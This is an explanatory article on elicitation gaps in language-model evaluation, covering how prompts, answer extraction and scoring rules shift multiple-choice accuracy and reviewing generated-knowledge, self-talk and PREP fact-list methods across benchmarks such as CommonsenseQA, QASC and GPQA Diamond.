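# Elicitation gaps in language-model evaluation: self-generated fact lists and multiple-choice accuracy

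## Multiple-choice tests and what an elicitation gap is

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers, academics and independent testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what these models can do. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice because a program can mark the answers quickly. People then quote the percentage of correct answers as the model's score.

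That percentage depends on the model, the questions and *elicitation*, which is everything a tester does at test time to get the model to show an ability. Elicitation includes the wording of the prompt (the text the model receives), worked examples, the number of steps, tools and the settings for choosing tokens. Two testers who put the same questions to the same model in different ways can get different percentages, and the difference is an *elicitation gap*. In one technique that researchers have studied, the model first writes down facts relevant to the question and then answers with those facts in its input. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) turned this technique into a two-step method.

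### From a question to a percentage

A multiple-choice question might ask which of these animals hatches from an egg: (A) a bat, (B) a dolphin, (C) a platypus or (D) an otter. The tester writes a prompt containing the question, the options and an instruction. A rule or a program then turns the model's output into one of the four options, a step known as *answer extraction*. The tester compares that option with the answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The accuracy is the average of these marks over all the questions.

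For example, on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a public leaderboard for a hard science test, the model receives a question and four lettered options, with instructions to reason step by step and end with a set sentence naming its choice. A search pattern then extracts the letter in brackets after words such as "answer is". *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that different extraction rules can produce different answers from the same output.

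A tester can also read the model's next-token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. Suppose that after the egg question the model gives 0.28 to A, 0.04 to B, 0.22 to C, 0.06 to D and 0.35 to the word "The", with the last 0.05 spread over everything else. A is the most likely of the four letters, so the tester takes the bat as the model's answer and marks it 0. If the same model writes its answer to the same question, taking the most likely token each time, it starts with "The" and might go on to write that the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs, so the answer is (C). That answer would be marked 1.

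Probability scoring has a variant, the cloze form, in which the prompt holds only the question and the tester scores the full text of each option. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) sets the two forms side by side. The score of an option a, made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, is the sum of their log-probabilities:

score(a) = log p(a₁ | question) + log p(a₂ | question, a₁) + …

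Liu and colleagues scored options with the same sum, which is known to favour short options because each extra token lowers it. Suppose "bat" is one token with probability 0.08 and "platypus" is three tokens with probabilities 0.06, 0.90 and 0.95. The sums are −2.53 and −2.97, so the model's answer is "bat". Dividing each sum by its number of tokens gives −2.53 and −0.99, which changes the answer to "platypus". Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), who propose a common standard for such tests in *OLMES*, note that smaller base models (models without later training to follow instructions) need the cloze form, while larger ones can handle lettered options.

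Testers often choose between the two methods based on compute and access. Scoring given options takes one pass through the model per option, while writing an answer takes one pass per token (*From Understanding to Generation*, 2025). But scoring requires seeing the model's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model may show few or none of them. Both methods are still used, sometimes in the same study. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), two models reasoned first, and the experimenters then compared the log-probabilities of the option letters. For a third model, they searched the full written response with ten text patterns, in order of priority.

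*Temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature T, the probability of drawing a token is proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability the model gave it. At T = 1, the model in the example would open with "A" in about 28 runs out of 100. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1. *MORABLES* (2025) points out that if the reply is a bare letter, it can differ from the option with the highest probability only when the temperature is above 0.

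Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Under probability scoring, a prompt that raised the probability of C from 0.22 to 0.27 would leave the score at 0, because A would still lead with 0.28. Raising C to 0.29 would change the score to 1 if A stayed at 0.28. A change in accuracy therefore reflects only the questions on which the leading option changed, so it can miss a broad shift in the probabilities or exaggerate a small one.

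### The gap, and what it is relative to

Write M for the model, D for the question set and s for the elicitation procedure. Then A(M, D, s) is the share of questions in D that M answers correctly under s, and the elicitation gap between two procedures is

gap = A(M, D, s₂) − A(M, D, s₁).

If a model gets 120 of 200 questions right under s₁ and 130 under s₂, the accuracies are 0.60 and 0.65 and the gap is 5 percentage points. The gap is negative if accuracy is lower under s₂. The tester should extract answers the same way under both, because otherwise the gap reflects changes in how the tester read the answers as well as changes in what the model wrote.

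A *direct prompt* gives the question and options and asks for an answer, without asking for reasoning or facts. A prompt is *zero-shot* if it contains no solved examples and *few-shot* if it contains some, typically a handful. A *chain of thought* is text in which the model works towards an answer before giving it. These methods can be combined. For example, Vals AI describes a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt and a few-shot one with five solved questions. "Zero-shot" can mean something else in older papers. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses it to mean that nobody had trained the model further on questions from the paper's set.

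A paper that reports an elicitation gap should name the baseline. Suppose the model above scores 0.60 with a direct prompt, 0.65 when it writes facts first and 0.68 with a chain of thought. Writing facts first is therefore 5 points better than the direct prompt but 3 points worse than the chain of thought. A paper that reports only the 5-point gain is accurate but omits a comparison that readers would want.

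A has a value only once s is specified, so none of the three figures is the real one. Reported scores also differ in practice. The developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version, while 16 runs by the research group Epoch AI averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Vals AI lists "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest" at 59.34%. Epoch AI attributes such differences to evaluation settings but cannot trace them exactly, since testers often do not publish their prompt and temperature. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI treats its own runs as a strong estimate of models' "actual accuracy". That phrase is reasonable as shorthand for accuracy under one documented procedure applied to every model, and Epoch AI warns that its scores may not carry over to other conditions.

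Accuracy also depends on how repeated answers to a question are combined. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with the same prompt. The answers varied between runs even at temperature 0. When a question counted as passed only if all 100 answers were correct, GPT-4o scored 5 points above the 25% expected from guessing, a margin that chance could explain. When 90 correct answers were enough, the margin was 11 points, and when a bare majority was enough, it was 22. Most published accuracies use a fourth standard, a plain average over one or more runs.

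### The question sets

Most experiments on fact lists and step-by-step prompts use a few benchmarks. For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to write questions about everyday life in which several wrong options relate to the subject in the same way as the right one. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, which is built from 1,326 facts of elementary science. Most of its questions require one of those facts and a piece of common knowledge. In *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019), the answer follows from two facts whose connecting idea does not appear in the question. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated. In NumerSense, by Lin and colleagues, the model fills a blank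 with "no" or a number word from zero to ten.

| Question set | Questions | Options | Chance level | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | "Where would I not want a fox?" (in a hen house) |
| OpenBookQA | 5,957 | 4 | 25% | "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" (a steel spoon) |
| QASC | 9,980 | 8 | 12.5% | "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" (producing electricity, by way of wind) |
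| StrategyQA | 2,780 | 2 | 50% | "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" (no) |
| NumerSense | 3,145 test items | 12 | 8.3% | "A bird usually has ___ legs" (two) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% | Which of four energy differences is large enough to tell two short-lived quantum states apart? |

OpenBookQA, QASC and StrategyQA come with supporting facts or passages that people wrote or selected, so they are well suited to testing whether facts help. In 2018, Mihaylov and colleagues gave a model both the science fact behind each question and the question writer's note of the extra knowledge needed. Accuracy rose to 76%, compared with about 92% for people. Even with the relevant facts supplied, the model often failed to combine them.

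The chance level is one divided by the number of options, but it is not always the right baseline. On StrategyQA's test questions, a program that always gives the more common answer scores 53.9%. On OpenBookQA, simple programs scored as high as 48%, and one kind that Mihaylov and colleagues tried ignored the question and looked only for a plausible option. A model can therefore beat chance by learning the question writers' habits.

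GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the six, is a selection from 448 questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the selection kept questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released. Some papers, including *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), do not print or paraphrase the questions, for fear of leakage. The best models now answer nearly all of them correctly. Vals AI, whose top score was 95.45% in September 2026, has stopped running the test on new releases, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. A new prompt can raise such a score by less than 4 points, though a bad prompt can still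 lower it a lot.

### An early gap: rewording factual queries

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, measured a gap of this kind before the present style of prompting existed. They mainly tested BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, on LAMA, a benchmark of facts written as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Earlier researchers had written one sentence by hand for each type of fact. Jiang and colleagues suspected that BERT might have been trained on the same fact in different words, so they collected alternative sentences by mining Wikipedia for phrases that link the two halves of known facts, and by translating existing prompts into German and back to paraphrase them.

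Some rewordings had large effects. For people's religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion". For athletes' positions, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised the score by 23 points.

The 8% overall improvement given in the paper's conclusion is in percentage points. The smaller version of BERT went from filling 31.1% of blanks correctly to 39.6%, averaged over 41 types of fact. That is a rise of 8.5 points, or about 27% more facts than before. BERT had no options to choose from, so it had to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary. The best method that used one prompt per type of fact reached 34.1%, and the rest of the gain came from combining many prompts with weights that the researchers had fitted on a separate set of known facts. The larger BERT gained more, going from 32.3% to 39.4% with one prompt per type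 of fact and to 43.9% with the weighted combination.

Some of the 8.5-point rise may come from better targeting of common answers. A few answers dominate some types of fact. For example, French is the correct answer for more than half of the native-language items, and always guessing the most common answer scores 22.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, the rise shrank to 3.8 points, from 22.8% to 26.6%.

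They concluded that models know more than earlier tests had indicated, and that any one prompt gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, since a fact that doesn't appear under one wording may appear under another. They also counted the facts that a model got right with at least one of their prompts, and the share reached 52.6% for the smaller BERT. That figure may overstate what the model knows, because each extra prompt is also another chance to be right by luck.

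The lower-bound argument applies only partly to multiple-choice tests. A model that lacks a fact will seldom fill in a blank correctly unless the answer is common, but a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate or understate what a model knows, and a prompt can raise the score without bringing out any knowledge.

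## Generated knowledge prompting with human-written examples

In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020), Shwartz, West and colleagues had language models write short pieces of background for multiple-choice questions, a year before Liu and colleagues published their two-step method. The models, mostly versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, continue a text and were not trained to follow instructions, so the researchers wrote the openings of useful questions and answers and had the models complete them.

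One test question, which mentions an internship, asks which of two graduates, Brett and Ian, took longer to find a job. The researchers added the words "What is the purpose of", and the model continued with "the internship?" They then added a matching answer opening, "The purpose of the internship is", and the model continued with "to help people find jobs". They called the finished answer a *clarification* and the whole procedure *self-talk*. The model wrote five questions for each question opening and ten answers for each question. A scoring model then scored every option with every clarification, and each option kept its best score.

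Accuracy rose on four of six benchmarks. On PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, it rose from 63.4% to 69.5%. These figures compare the best set-up with clarifications to the best one without, and the two sometimes used different models. The average gain on PIQA across the scoring models was about 4 points. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.9%. Facts from ConceptNet, the knowledge base behind that benchmark's questions, also lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average.

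Shwartz and colleagues also asked online workers to rate clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers found only about 40% of them helpful. The researchers suggest that an unhelpful clarification may still raise an option's probability by sharing words with it.

### From five examples to one answer

Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed openings with examples. For each benchmark, they wrote a prompt with a short instruction, five questions each paired with a useful statement, and a space for the new question. One NumerSense example pairs "penguins have [blank] wings" with "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." Their rule was that a statement should lay out the reasoning without giving the answer, so "Penguins have two wings" would have been a poor example. They did not always follow this rule, since they also paired "there are [blank] feet in a yard"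 with "A yard is three feet," which gives the answer.

The researchers gave the prompt to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, with the question but not its answer options. GPT-3 generated M = 20 statements per question, each at most 64 tokens long, and the researchers removed repeated and empty ones. They sampled each token from the most likely candidates that together held half the probability, which allows some variety and excludes unlikely words.

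A different model usually gave the answer. In the main experiments it was T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. T5 read the question up to 21 times, once alone and once after each statement. Write q₀ for the bare question and qₘ for the question with statement m in front of it. For each reading, the researchers turned the log-probability sums described earlier into probabilities that add up to 1 over the options. The score of option a is then its highest probability under any of the readings:

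score(a) = max[ p(a | q₀), p(a | q₁), …, p(a | q_M) ]

The answer is the option with the highest score, so it depends only on the reading in which T5 was most confident.

For example, on a QASC question about what sponges primarily eat, T5 gave "cartilage" a probability of 0.95 and the correct answer, "krill and plankton", 0.00. With the statement "Sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms" added, it gave "krill and plankton" 0.99. That became the final answer because 0.99 is higher than the 0.95 for "cartilage" without the statement. If the statement had raised "krill and plankton" only to 0.94, the answer would have stayed "cartilage".

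The margin can be much smaller. In one true-or-false item, a model assigned a probability of 1.00 to "true" for the claim that golfers try to get a higher point total than others. When the prompt included the statement "The player with the lowest score wins", the model assigned a probability of 1.00 to "false". The method chose "false", so the decision depended on digits beyond the second decimal place.

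Liu and colleagues tried two other ways to combine the readings:

sum: score(a) = p(a | q₀) + p(a | q₁) + … + p(a | q_M)

product: score(a) = p(a | q₀) × p(a | q₁) × … × p(a | q_M)

Suppose that on a question with two options, 20 of the 21 readings give the right option a probability of 0.80 and the last gives the wrong option 0.97. The maximum picks the wrong option, while the sum and the product pick the right one. Taking the maximum lets one confident mistake decide the answer, but it also lets one good statement outweigh 20 useless ones. On QASC, the maximum scored 58.32%, slightly better than the sum (56.26%) and the product (55.94%).

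### The gains and the controls

The generated statements improved T5's accuracy on all three benchmarks where it was tested without training on the benchmark's own questions. Accuracy rose from 64.05% to 72.47% on NumerSense, from 39.89% to 47.26% on CommonsenseQA and from 44.89% to 55.00% on QASC. Gains were smaller for versions of T5 that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on questions of the same kind.

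In the controls, other text came before the question. *Random sentences* are text that GPT-3 wrote without being shown the question. *Continuations* are text it wrote by carrying on from the question. *Guessed answers* are 20 answers it wrote to the question after being shown five solved ones. *Retrieved facts* came from outside sources, and for QASC they were the facts people had used to write each question. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the development questions, the part of a benchmark researchers use to try out methods. CommonsenseQA 2.0 is a separate set of true-or-false statements.

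| Text before the question | NumerSense, T5 | CommonsenseQA, T5 | QASC, T5 | CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned | CommonsenseQA 2.0, fine-tuned | QASC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 39.89 | 48.16 | 85.18 | 69.9 | 81.75 |
| Random sentences | 68.5 | 21.79 | 49.35 | 85.42 | 70.37 | 82.18 |
| Continuations | 70.5 | 42.51 | 55.83 | 85.34 | 70.92 | 82.61 |
| Guessed answers | 73.0 | 51.84 | 52.48 | 84.93 | 69.22 | 81.53 |
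| Generated statements | 78.0 | 47.26 | 58.32 | 85.34 | 72.37 | 84.02 |
| Retrieved facts | – | – | 76.89 | – | 74.0 | 90.06 |

Random sentences lowered T5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 21.79%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, but did not lower it on the other two datasets. A study that used only CommonsenseQA and compared generated statements with random ones would have found a benefit of more than 25 points, although the gain over the question alone was 7 points.

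Generated statements did not help the fine-tuned CommonsenseQA model more than random sentences did. It scored 85.34% with generated statements and 85.42% with random sentences, a difference of less than one question in a thousand. The model already did well on these questions, and the facts added little, at least in the form GPT-3 wrote them.

Guessed answers led to higher accuracy than generated statements in only one column, T5 on CommonsenseQA (51.84% against 47.26%). A statement can contain the answer in another form, as the example about feet in a yard does, so T5 may be copying GPT-3's answer more than reasoning from a fact. In the other five columns the statements did better, by 5 points on NumerSense and almost 6 on QASC, so copying is unlikely to be the only explanation.

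When GPT-3 answered the questions itself, given a few solved examples, it scored 71.58% on CommonsenseQA and 66.09% on QASC, well above T5's scores with GPT-3's statements. T5's gains on those two sets may therefore come largely from information supplied by a stronger model. The gains show that GPT-3 could write useful text, but they are much weaker evidence of what T5 had already learned.

Part of the method's improvement comes from using GPT-3, not from the five human-written examples. Liu and colleagues reran self-talk with GPT-3 generating the knowledge and T5 answering the questions, keeping the old templates. This time self-talk raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 39.89% to 45.37%. Human-written examples added only another 1.89 points.

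### GPT-3 with its own statements

One experiment comes closer to measuring an elicitation gap, because GPT-3 both wrote the statements and answered the questions. On NumerSense, GPT-3 scored 9.0 points higher with its own statements than without them. It had no documents or stronger model to draw on, so apart from the five examples, whatever helped it was already in its weights. Liu and colleagues describe this as amplifying useful knowledge that the model already has.

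People wrote the five examples, which show what kind of fact the benchmark calls for, including a few number facts. The bare question came without such help, so part of the 9 points could reflect guidance from the researchers. The result also covers only one model on one benchmark. The controls in the table all used T5 or its fine-tuned versions to answer, so they don't show how GPT-3 would have done with 20 continuations of the question.

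### How much could come from having 21 prompts?

With generated statements, the model gets up to 21 attempts at each question, compared with one for the baseline. The maximum rule selects one of the resulting answers without using the answer key, so a program that guessed at random among four options each time would still score 25%. If a question were instead marked correct whenever any attempt gave the right answer, the same program would score 99.8% with 21 attempts.

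More readings could also help by making the result less dependent on one unlucky wording. Jiang and colleagues got much of their gain on BERT from combining prompts. The random sentences are a partial check of this, since they went through the same procedure with the same number of samples. They added 1.0 point on NumerSense and 1.2 on QASC, about a tenth of what the generated statements added. But irrelevant text can distract a model, which might hide a benefit from the extra readings.

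Continuations are a fairer comparison because they stay on topic. They account for 3.0 of the 10.5 points gained on NumerSense, 2.6 of 7.4 on CommonsenseQA and 7.7 of 10.2 on QASC. Three quarters of the QASC gain therefore appeared without prompting the model for knowledge. A continuation may contain a fact or the answer itself, so these shares cannot be attributed to the number of readings alone.

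Varying the size of the model that writes the statements gives better evidence that their content matters. Statements from the full GPT-3 raised T5's score on NumerSense by 10.5 points, and statements from a version with 6.7 billion parameters raised it by 5.0. Those from versions with 1.3 and 0.4 billion parameters gave no significant improvement. If extra readings of the question were enough, the small models' statements should have helped as well.

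The number of statements still mattered on QASC, where accuracy rose as the researchers added statements, levelled off at 20 and then began to fall. Choosing 20 after seeing such a curve can inflate the measured gain, but the gain on QASC's separate test questions was just as large, at 10.1 points. Liu and colleagues did not include a more direct test, which would give the model 21 rewordings of the question with no added facts and apply the same maximum rule. On their evidence, most of the NumerSense gain probably comes from the content of the statements, but it is uncertain how much of the QASC gain comes from their content and how much from their number.

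### What people made of the statements

Two NLP specialists rated up to 50 statements from each of two datasets, NumerSense and QASC, without knowing whether a statement had made T5's answer better or worse. They judged 83% factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. A helpful statement supports the correct answer directly or indirectly, and a harmful one contradicts it or supports a wrong option.

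The ratings cover only statements that T5 relied on and that changed whether its answer was right. Statements that didn't change this might be more or less accurate. Liu and colleagues also looked at statements that the maximum rule did not select and found them slightly less factual and less helpful.

Among statements that corrected an answer, the raters called 93% helpful, far above the 40% for self-talk, though the two figures come from different benchmarks and different kinds of rater. Among statements that made a correct answer wrong, they called 21% helpful and 39% harmful. Since 72% were helpful overall, about 70% of the rated statements must have corrected an answer and about 30% must have spoiled one. A net gain of 10 points can therefore include many new mistakes.

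### ChatGPT and its own descriptions

Bian, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT on 11 commonsense benchmarks. They first recorded its answers to 100 questions from each benchmark (52 from the smallest). They then chose about 20 questions per benchmark, half of which it had answered correctly where possible, and asked it directly what knowledge each one required.

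ChatGPT listed 3.9 items per question on average. Human judges found that the lists covered 84% of the necessary knowledge, but only 56% of the items were needed. For a question about making an outdoor pillow from a tin can or a trash bag, ChatGPT listed how to tie a rubber band but left out that cans are hard and bags are soft.

The researchers turned the items into questions, such as whether ChatGPT understood what an outdoor pillow is. They collected 775 descriptions, averaging 136 words each. About 83% were accurate, close to the rate for GPT-3's statements, though 26% contained irrelevant or misleading material. They then asked the original question again with the descriptions placed before it.

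Accuracy did not improve consistently. Over the 11 sets, 28 of 99 wrong answers became right and 24 of 121 right answers became wrong. The sample contained far more wrong answers than ChatGPT normally gave, so this small net gain does not mean that accuracy would rise overall. On NumerSense, ChatGPT had originally answered 79 of 100 questions correctly. In the sample, 4 of 10 right answers became wrong and 4 of 10 wrong answers became right. At those rates, ChatGPT would lose about 32 correct answers and gain about 8 over the 100 questions, a fall of about 23 points.

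Weighting the other sets in the same way gives an average fall of about 8 points, with a standard error of about 3. Accuracy rose on OpenBookQA, with 5 of 10 wrong answers corrected and none of the right ones lost. The figures for individual sets are very rough because each set has so few questions. Bian and colleagues also did not repeat the questions without the descriptions, so some changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between runs. However, such variation would tend to cancel out in the weighted average and would not by itself explain a fall.

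Bian and colleagues also gave ChatGPT explanations written by people for 20 CommonsenseQA questions. With one set of explanations, ChatGPT corrected 4 of its 10 wrong answers. With another, it corrected 8 but changed 1 of its 10 right answers to a wrong one. Better facts therefore seem to help ChatGPT, although it sometimes failed to use them. The researchers suspect its own descriptions added little because it already had that knowledge when it first answered.

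The procedures differ too much for this to count as a failed replication of Liu and colleagues. ChatGPT saw no examples of a good statement. It also received all its descriptions together, so a poor one could not be passed over in favour of a better one. Finally, it wrote its answers freely, so it could reject both options and be marked wrong, as it did with the pillow, whereas GPT-3 had to choose one.

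### Tests on newer models

Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, kept the human-written examples and tested two later models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each model received three examples and generated one commonsense statement about a pair of sentences. In a separate call, it then labeled the first sentence as supporting the second, contradicting it or doing neither. The task resembles multiple choice because these three labels are fixed. The sentence pairs came from the benchmarks SNLI, which uses short image captions, and ANLI, which people wrote to be hard for models.

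| Model and benchmark | Without statement | With statement | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI | 69.53% | 65.94% | −3.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 76.84% | 79.17% | +2.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ANLI | 63.25% | 63.84% | +0.59 |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 68.61% | 66.77% | −1.84 |

The overall changes are small because large gains and losses cancel out. With a generated statement, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on ANLI rose from about 66% to 80% on supporting pairs but fell from 76% to 43% on pairs where the right label was "neither". A statement seems to push the model towards a definite verdict whether or not the sentences justify one. In one case, the first sentence described a woman helping a girl with an experiment, and the second called them mother and child. The generated statement was that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, and the model wrongly concluded that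 the second sentence followed from the first.

Jayaweera and colleagues report a consistent gain of 3.87 to 8.5 points when the model used only statements that another model had rated as very helpful. The rating model had access to the correct label, so the gain is an estimate of what good selection might achieve, and a tester without the answer key could not reproduce it.

In a larger experiment on ordinary multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, with the same answer extraction throughout. The technique closest to generated knowledge has the model write a background document and then answer from it. On eight models run without built-in reasoning, including Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, this lowered accuracy by 2.95 points compared with a direct prompt. Prompts that asked for reasoning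 raised accuracy by about 4 to 5 points on the same questions.

The largest gain in that group, 4.69 points, came from having the model write similar multiple-choice questions and then answer with those in view. Text that a model writes for itself can apparently help even where a background document does not, although this technique's results did not differ significantly from those of simply asking the model to reason step by step. On four models that reason by default, no technique changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

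Both of these newer experiments give the model a single statement or document rather than repeating Liu and colleagues' full procedure, so the model cannot fall back on the bare question or a better statement. They are a fair guide to the effect of adding one piece of generated background to a recent model's prompt, which has a small or negative average benefit. It is an open question whether 20 sampled statements and the maximum rule would still help such a model.

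## Fact lists from a plain instruction, and who delivers them

Liu and colleagues wrote five examples for each benchmark to show GPT-3 what a useful statement looks like. Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, replaced the examples with a plain instruction that suits almost any question. Their method, PREP, uses two *instances* of a model, which are separate conversations with the same weights and no shared text. The researchers ask the first instance to list "specific facts that seem most relevant to answering the question", without answering it. They then give the list and the question to the second instance and ask for an answer.

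The message presents the facts as if the user had supplied them and does not disclose that a model wrote them. In an earlier version of the paper, Yu and colleagues explained this choice by saying that models "seem to treat user inputs as more credible than their own outputs". They later dropped that sentence and argued that PREP makes better use of a model's ability to follow instructions. In both versions they conclude that facts help more when the user appears to provide them.

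### Seven ways to ask the same question

Yu and colleagues compared PREP with six other prompts.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Direct | The question and the format for the answer |
| Step by step | The same message, and a reply that already begins "Let's think step by step" |
| Plan-and-solve | The same message, and a reply that already begins with a promise to understand the problem, make a plan and carry it out |
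| One message | The question, with a request to list relevant facts before answering |
| Two messages | First the question and a request for facts only, then a request for the answer |
| List copied | As with two messages, but the second message also repeats the model's list as relevant facts |
| Two instances (PREP) | In a fresh conversation, the list followed by the question |

All seven prompts include an instruction to finish with a set phrase such as "my answer is a)". With the direct prompt, the model can therefore explain its answer first but is not asked to. PREP's last message also includes an instruction to consider the question using common sense and the information. A gain over the direct prompt could come partly from that extra instruction, which Yu and colleagues did not test without the facts. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also did not run a control with irrelevant text.

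On one question set, they reran the four fact conditions with a more specific request. They asked the model to list the parts of each object in the question and the material of each part, instead of asking for relevant facts. Unlike the *general-facts* request, this *object-specific* request requires the tester to know what kind of knowledge is needed to answer the questions.

### The questions and the models

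The question set for the object-specific request has 100 questions about shared materials. Yu and colleagues built it from An and Schubert's collection of the parts and materials of mostly man-made objects. For each question, they looked for two objects that share a material and a third that has no material in common with one of them. For example, a windshield wiper and a pop-up mosquito net both contain metal, while a clear vase shares no material with the net. The question is whether the wiper or the vase is less likely to be partly made of a material found in the net, and the answer marked correct is the vase.

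The researchers chose the 100 sets of objects by hand, corrected errors and made each letter the right answer 50 times. They developed PREP on these questions, which may have given it an advantage on them. The 500 questions they took from each of CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenBookQA are a fairer test.

The researchers used Microsoft's Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 and Command-R, with 35 billion each, all at temperature 0. According to the earlier version of the paper, the models ran in compressed form, with 3 or 4 bits per weight, to fit on one graphics card. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did no better than guessing on the shared-material questions under any prompt. They barely did better even when the researchers gave them the right materials, so at least part of their trouble was in using facts rather than recalling them.

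### The gain depends on the baseline

The table shows accuracy in per cent with the general-facts request, averaged over the three models. The PREP figure for StrategyQA is 76.33, the average of the three models' scores, although the paper's summary table lists 76.44.

| Condition | Shared materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 58.67 | 76.93 | 72.73 | 86.67 |
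| Step by step | 65.33 | 73.20 | 72.07 | 84.53 |
| Plan-and-solve | 67.00 | 71.07 | 74.80 | 84.80 |
| One message | 65.67 | 73.40 | 74.73 | 86.00 |
| Two messages | 59.67 | 74.53 | 74.53 | 83.07 |
| List copied | 64.00 | 75.20 | 74.47 | 85.27 |
| Two instances (PREP) | 67.67 | 77.67 | 76.33 | 88.33 |

PREP has the highest average on all four sets. Compared with the direct prompt, it gained 3.60 points on StrategyQA, 1.67 on OpenBookQA and only 0.73 on CommonsenseQA, which is 11 more right answers out of 1,500. Yu and colleagues emphasise its larger lead, about 4 points on the three public sets, over the step-by-step prompt, which did worse than the direct prompt on those sets.

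On the shared-material questions, the direct prompt scored lowest, 9 points below PREP. Plan-and-solve got only two fewer of the 300 questions right than PREP did. Across the four sets, PREP led the next-best prompt by 0.67 to 1.67 points.

The earlier version of the paper used 200 questions from each public set. PREP then beat the direct prompt by 3.17 points on CommonsenseQA and 7.00 on StrategyQA, while on OpenBookQA each of the three models scored the same with both prompts. With 500 questions, the gains on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA fell to about half or less, and a gain appeared on OpenBookQA. The reported standard errors for a single model's score are 4 to 5 points on the 100 shared-material questions and about 2 points or less on 500 questions, so differences of a point or two between prompts are weak evidence.

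### Results by model

| Question set and model | Direct | Step by step | Plan-and-solve | List copied | PREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared materials, Phi-3 | 67 | 78 | 72 | 70 | 70 |
| Shared materials, Aya 23 | 55 | 59 | 63 | 64 | 67 |
| Shared materials, Command-R | 54 | 59 | 66 | 58 | 66 |
| CommonsenseQA, Phi-3 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 72.6 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Aya 23 | 83.0 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
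| CommonsenseQA, Command-R | 74.6 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| StrategyQA, Phi-3 | 63.0 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| StrategyQA, Aya 23 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| StrategyQA, Command-R | 78.8 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA, Phi-3 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 92.2 | 87.2 | 88.2 |
| OpenBookQA, Aya 23 | 87.4 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
| OpenBookQA, Command-R | 82.2 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 86.6 |

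On each public dataset, most of PREP's 4-point lead over step-by-step prompting comes from one model. On CommonsenseQA, that model is Aya 23, which scored 83.0% with the direct prompt, 72.4% with step-by-step prompting and 82.6% with PREP. PREP's 10-point advantage therefore only recovers what step-by-step prompting had lost. On OpenBookQA, Aya 23 scored 10.8 points higher with PREP than with step-by-step prompting. Of these, 8.0 points recover a similar loss and 2.8 are an improvement over the direct prompt. On StrategyQA, the large gain comes from Phi-3.

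On the shared-material questions, Phi-3 scored 70% with PREP, down from 78% with the step-by-step prompt. The object-specific version of PREP lowered its score to 62%, below the 67% it scored with the direct prompt. These losses appear only in the paper's appendix. The table in the main text gives the averages and the results for Command-R, which improved from 59% with the step-by-step prompt to 66% with PREP and 74% with the object-specific version.

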